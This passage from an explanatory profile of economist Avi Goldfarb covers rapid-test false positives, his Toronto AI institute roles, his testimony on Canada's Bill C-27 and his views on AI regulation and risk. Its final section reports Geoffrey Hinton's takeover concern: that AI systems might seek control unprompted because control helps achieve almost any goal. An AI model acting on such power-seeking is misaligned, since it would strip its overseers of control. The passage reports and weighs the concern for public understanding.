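Many readers took this to mean that the tests were bad. Gans, in *What does a positive RAT result mean?*, explained that the percentage depends on how many people are infected. Suppose 10,000 workers take a test that catches every infection but wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. If 1 percent of the workers are infected, the test finds all 100 and also flags 99 healthy people, so about half of the positives are false. If 10 percent are infected, the same test, with the same accuracy, finds 1,000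 and flags 90 healthy people, so only about 8 percent of the positives are false.

Few of the workers in the program were infected, so a small error rate meant that a large share of the positive results were false. The 462 false positives were only about 1 in 2,000 tests, and 278 of them came from a single batch of Abbott's Panbio test used at two workplaces. Without that batch, the share of positive results that were false falls from 42 percent to about 22 percent. According to ContagionLive's *High False Positive Rate with Rapid Antigen Test for SARS-CoV-2*, the letter stressed that a good data system makes it possible to spot a bad batch within 24 hours, so that workers can return and employers can throw the tests away. Goldfarb wrote about these false positives again in a 2025 paper with Dinara Akchurina, an assistant professor of marketing at Rotman.

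A longer paper on the program, *Large-scale implementation of rapid antigen testing system for COVID-19 in workplaces* by Rosella, Agrawal and colleagues, followed the letter in February 2022. It reported that the tests had found 473 infected people without symptoms, all confirmed by PCR, and that one in every 4,300 tests gave a false positive, too few to disrupt work much. OHS Reps' *Rapid testing at work works well* noted that most employers rated the program highly.

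## Ties to Toronto's AI institutes and testimony on AI law

Goldfarb also has ties to the Vector Institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, and the Acceleration Consortium, all research bodies in Toronto. These ties are looser than his posts at Rotman and CDL, and it is harder to tell what work came from them.

The Vector Institute, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Hinton and others founded in 2017, does AI research, trains specialists, and helps companies and public bodies adopt AI. Goldfarb became a faculty affiliate in 2018, according to his CV, Rotman School of Management's *Avi Goldfarb* (2022). Faculty affiliates are professors who work elsewhere and have a formal but limited tie to the institute. Vector Institute's *Newsroom* lists more than 100 of them, including Roger Melko, the physicist who wrote the quantum computing paper with Goldfarb and Bova.

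The Schwartz Reisman Institute, part of the University of Toronto, studies how AI and other technologies affect society. The institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes one of its current projects, a three-year, US$3.6 million study of how to design AI for people's long-term well-being and not just their short-term satisfaction. Goldfarb's CV dates his affiliation with the institute to 2020. It also lists a 2022 paper, with Hilary Evans Cameron and Leah Morris, on using AI to reduce wrongful denials of refugee claims. The paper's topic is close to the institute's subject, but the CV does not link the two.

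It is unclear whether Goldfarb is still an affiliate of Schwartz Reisman. The Vector Institute's biography, *Avi Goldfarb*, mentions an honor from 2026 but not Schwartz Reisman. The Acceleration Consortium's and the university's biographies list the affiliation, but they name *Prediction Machines* and not the 2022 book, so their text is probably old. He may have left, or Vector's biography may just leave the affiliation out.

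### Self-driving laboratories

The Acceleration Consortium, also at the University of Toronto, builds "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI chooses the experiments and robots run them. To find a battery material that holds more charge, for example, the software predicts from earlier results which untried recipe is worth testing next. Robots make and test it, and the software uses the result to choose the next recipe. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist who left Harvard for Toronto in 2018, created the consortium, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Automating Scientific Discovery*. Axios reported in *Self-driving labs are the new AI asset* (2024) that the Canadian government is putting $200 million into the work, its largest research grant ever.

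The case for self-driving labs is that there are more possible materials than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can try them all. The Acceleration Consortium's *What is an SDL?* says that bringing a new material to market takes an average of $100 million and 20 years, and that these labs can cut this to "as little as" $1 million and one year.

That is a best case, and researchers usually measure something narrower. Adesiji and Brown (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, review two measures. The acceleration factor measures how much faster a lab reaches a given result than a reference method. If the reference method needs 300 experiments and the self-driving lab needs 60, the factor is 5. The enhancement factor measures how much better the lab's result is. Neither includes the years a company spends learning to manufacture a material, proving it is safe and finding buyers,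 so a lab that needs a fifth of the experiments will not get a material to market in a fifth of the time.

Goldfarb is presumably involved in those later steps. The Acceleration Consortium lists him on its scientific leadership team, with "commercialization" as his research area, and Vector's biography calls him a "research lead" at the consortium. He probably joined after April 2022, because his CV from that month does not mention the consortium. The consortium also funds his research, according to his disclosure statement for a recent working paper with Gans.

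His contribution to the consortium is unclear, since his profile there lists no publications and no self-driving lab. His distinction between prediction and judgment is relevant to such labs, because people would still have to decide whether, for example, a longer-lasting battery is worth a higher price. But this example applies his general ideas and is not a finding about the labs.

### Testimony on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

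None of these titles is good evidence of Goldfarb's influence at the institutes or of his views on AI policy. Vector does not need its 100-odd affiliates to agree, and Toronto's AI researchers have different priorities. Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the university, wants independent researchers to test powerful models for cybersecurity threats before companies release them, according to Pinto (2026), in *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*. Goldfarb has mostly warned against making AI harder to use. (Both could be right, since Papernot is talking about models and Goldfarb about their uses.)

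Goldfarb's testimony in Parliament is better evidence of his views. On November 23, 2023, he appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, which was studying Bill C-27. The bill combined a new consumer privacy law, a tribunal for privacy cases, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The committee's transcript, *Evidence* (2023), lists him as appearing "as an individual," and he introduced himself with his Rotman posts and did not mention the institutes.

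He told the MPs that a big worry for Canada was having too little AI. The country was a leader in AI research, he said, but its productivity was weak, and its standard of living could stagnate without more AI. He still largely supported the bill. He praised it for making a person responsible for every AI system and for its approach to transparency, under which companies would explain how and why they used a system but would not have to give a simplified, possibly misleading account of the algorithm.

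His main objection was that the bill seemed to require perfection. He read it as prohibiting any bias in an AI system's output, when it should have compared the system with the people who make the same decisions now. Suppose a bank's loan officers wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants from a minority group, and an AI system would wrongly reject 4 percent. If the law bans all bias in AI, the bank has to keep using the loan officers, with their higher error rate. He made the same argument about self-driving cars, which will certainly injure people but may injure far fewer than human drivers do.

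The bill was less strict than that, because its definition of bias covered only unequal treatment "without justification." The comparison with people also has a weakness, which Goldfarb had pointed out ten months earlier. An applicant rejected by one biased loan officer can try another bank, but that doesn't help if every bank uses the same biased software. A system can therefore be less biased than the average loan officer and still leave some people worse off.

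He also thought the bill defined AI too broadly, since it covered machine learning "or other technique" for making predictions and decisions. Under that definition, an employer that averaged applicants' test scores and automatically advanced everyone above the average would be using an AI system. Goldfarb suggested "another AI technique" instead. That wording would have excluded simple averaging, but it is partly circular, so regulators or courts would have had to decide the hard cases.

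On privacy, he drew on his experience with startups. A company would have to pay for an audit by the privacy commissioner even if the commissioner found nothing wrong, and he said this "may very well kill" a CDL startup. He wanted the government to cover reasonable costs when an audit found no problems. But he warned against basing the rules on a firm's number of employees, because that would give small firms a reason not to grow.

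Goldfarb considered the bill friendlier to innovation than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. He said the GDPR had reduced innovation and helped the largest companies where authorities had enforced it. He had studied earlier European privacy rules with Tucker. Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer at the same hearing, called the GDPR a success because companies had learned what it required and now used its language in North American contracts. These views are compatible, since companies can learn to follow a law that also reduces innovation.

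Goldfarb himself gave one argument for a law. Small companies would have to pay for lawyers, he said, but without legislation customers would not trust them with their data. Another argument was that the bill would have applied before any harm occurred. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, urged the committee in February 2024 to pass even an imperfect law quickly because AI was advancing fast.

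Guilmain thought the bill's AI and privacy parts were "probably unrelated" and preferred the privacy part. Another witness said the AI act needed a "complete restart" and criticized the attention to "existential harms" that nobody could quantify, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, later reminded MPs that it had failed, according to openparliament.ca. In June 2026 the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology was again studying how to regulate AI, according to its *Evidence* (2026).

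### His 2025 warning about regulation

By mid-2025 Goldfarb sounded more worried about regulation. He told the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's podcast that governments were investing in AI for health care and public services while considering rules that could make those uses illegal or too complicated to bother with. He was most concerned about health care, where he worried that Canadians' fear of making it slightly worse would lead them to give up the chance to make it much better.

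He thought the United States had regulated AI "very well." It enforced existing laws against people who used AI to break them and challenged Google and others over competition, but it did not require approval for each important use. He acknowledged that European academics thought the opposite.

Goldfarb still wanted a law that made a human responsible for every AI action, and he said C-27 had encouraged him for this reason. He spoke as if the bill were still pending, though it had died months earlier. The Chamber's summary, the Business Data Lab's *AI at the Margins*, uses C-27 as its example of overregulation, a harsher judgment than Goldfarb's.

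Regulation of this kind cannot explain why Canada was already behind in adopting AI. C.D. Howe Institute (2025) cites a study that ranked Canada 20th among the mostly rich countries of the OECD in business adoption of AI. The study used data from 2021, the year before the government introduced C-27. On the podcast, Goldfarb attributed the lag to caution. He and Agrawal had met many Canadian executives who found AI exciting but wanted someone else in their industry to figure out how to use it. His warning is therefore about what new rules might do, and his best evidence is the GDPR.

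He also has a financial interest in the question. In his disclosure statement, he lists investments in several AI startups and a consulting company whose clients have included Microsoft and Meta. But he has worked for Canadian and US competition authorities and was an expert witness in Epic Games' Australian cases against Google and Apple, so his clients have been on both sides of disputes over big technology companies.

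### The risks he names, and Hinton's warnings

Goldfarb gave his fullest account of AI's risks on Adventures in Machine Learning in January 2023. He said AI could discriminate at scale, take over the work that gives people meaning, and increase inequality by concentrating power in a few companies or people. He said he was optimistic about all three, but he explained why only for discrimination.

His reason was that software is much easier to check for bias than people are. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan helped send employers similar résumés under names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal. The study took thousands of hours and showed that employers discriminated on average, but not which ones did. About 15 years later, Mullainathan used a simulation to test a medical algorithm for bias. By his account, the simulation took about two hours, and the researchers could then improve the algorithm.

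Goldfarb's other example was a company that had mostly hired white men. An AI system could predict fairly well which white men would succeed there, but its predictions for other applicants were very uncertain, and the company would normally reject anyone it was unsure about. The solution was to hire some people with high potential and learn from how they did. Goldfarb described this as something the company had done, but the researchers, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, tested the idea on records of past applicants. Goldfarb acknowledged that both examples depend on someone in charge wanting to find the bias.

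In 2025 he returned to the subject of work, arguing that when AI automates one person's task, it often helps someone else. Software that makes diagnoses would take over part of a doctor's job but let nurses and pharmacists do more. He compared programmers to taxi drivers. Uber and Lyft created a huge number of driving jobs but lowered the pay of people who already drove taxis. Similarly, fewer graduates might start at US$200,000 while many more found programming jobs at $75,000. This is plausible, but it concerns jobs and pay, while his worry in 2023 had been about meaning.

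His co-author Agrawal has since helped organize a more cautionary statement. Hemmadi (2026), in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI's impact must be studied*, reported that more than 200 researchers and executives had warned of possible "large-scale job displacement" while also saying that living standards could rise greatly.

Goldfarb told MPs that data alone should not create monopolies, because each extra piece of data is worth less than the one before. Halving the error in a simple average, for example, takes four times as much data. He added that a company could still gain too much power by controlling something else that AI needs, such as cloud computing. This is a large exception because the most advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing.

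Goldfarb's list does not include Geoffrey Hinton's greatest fear, that AI may become more intelligent than people and take control from them. Hinton argues that copies of a digital system can share everything each one learns, so together they can learn far more than any person. He also argues that a system might seek control without being asked to, because more control helps achieve almost any goal. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and later that month he signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In December 2024, he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent.

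Goldfarb did not discuss losing control of AI in his testimony or in either interview. The closest he came was insisting that machines do not make decisions. In 2025 he said that even when a company automates a decision, people have decided what good output looks like, and that for a chatbot those people work at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. He and Jon Lindsay similarly argued in a 2022 paper on AI in war that the technology makes humans more important.

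This is a good principle for assigning blame, since it stops companies from using their software as an excuse. But it does not address Hinton's fear that the people who train a system may fail to give it the goals they intended, because holding them legally responsible would not give them back control.

Hinton's estimate also has a weakness, because it is a personal judgment with no past cases to check it against, whereas researchers can already measure discrimination and changes in pay. He has also been wrong about how fast AI would change a profession. At CDL's 2016 conference, he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists ten years later, which is consistent with Goldfarb's argument that adoption is slow. But slow adoption by hospitals is weak evidence of how capable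 AI will become, and Goldfarb admitted in 2025 that he had underestimated how quickly AI would improve.
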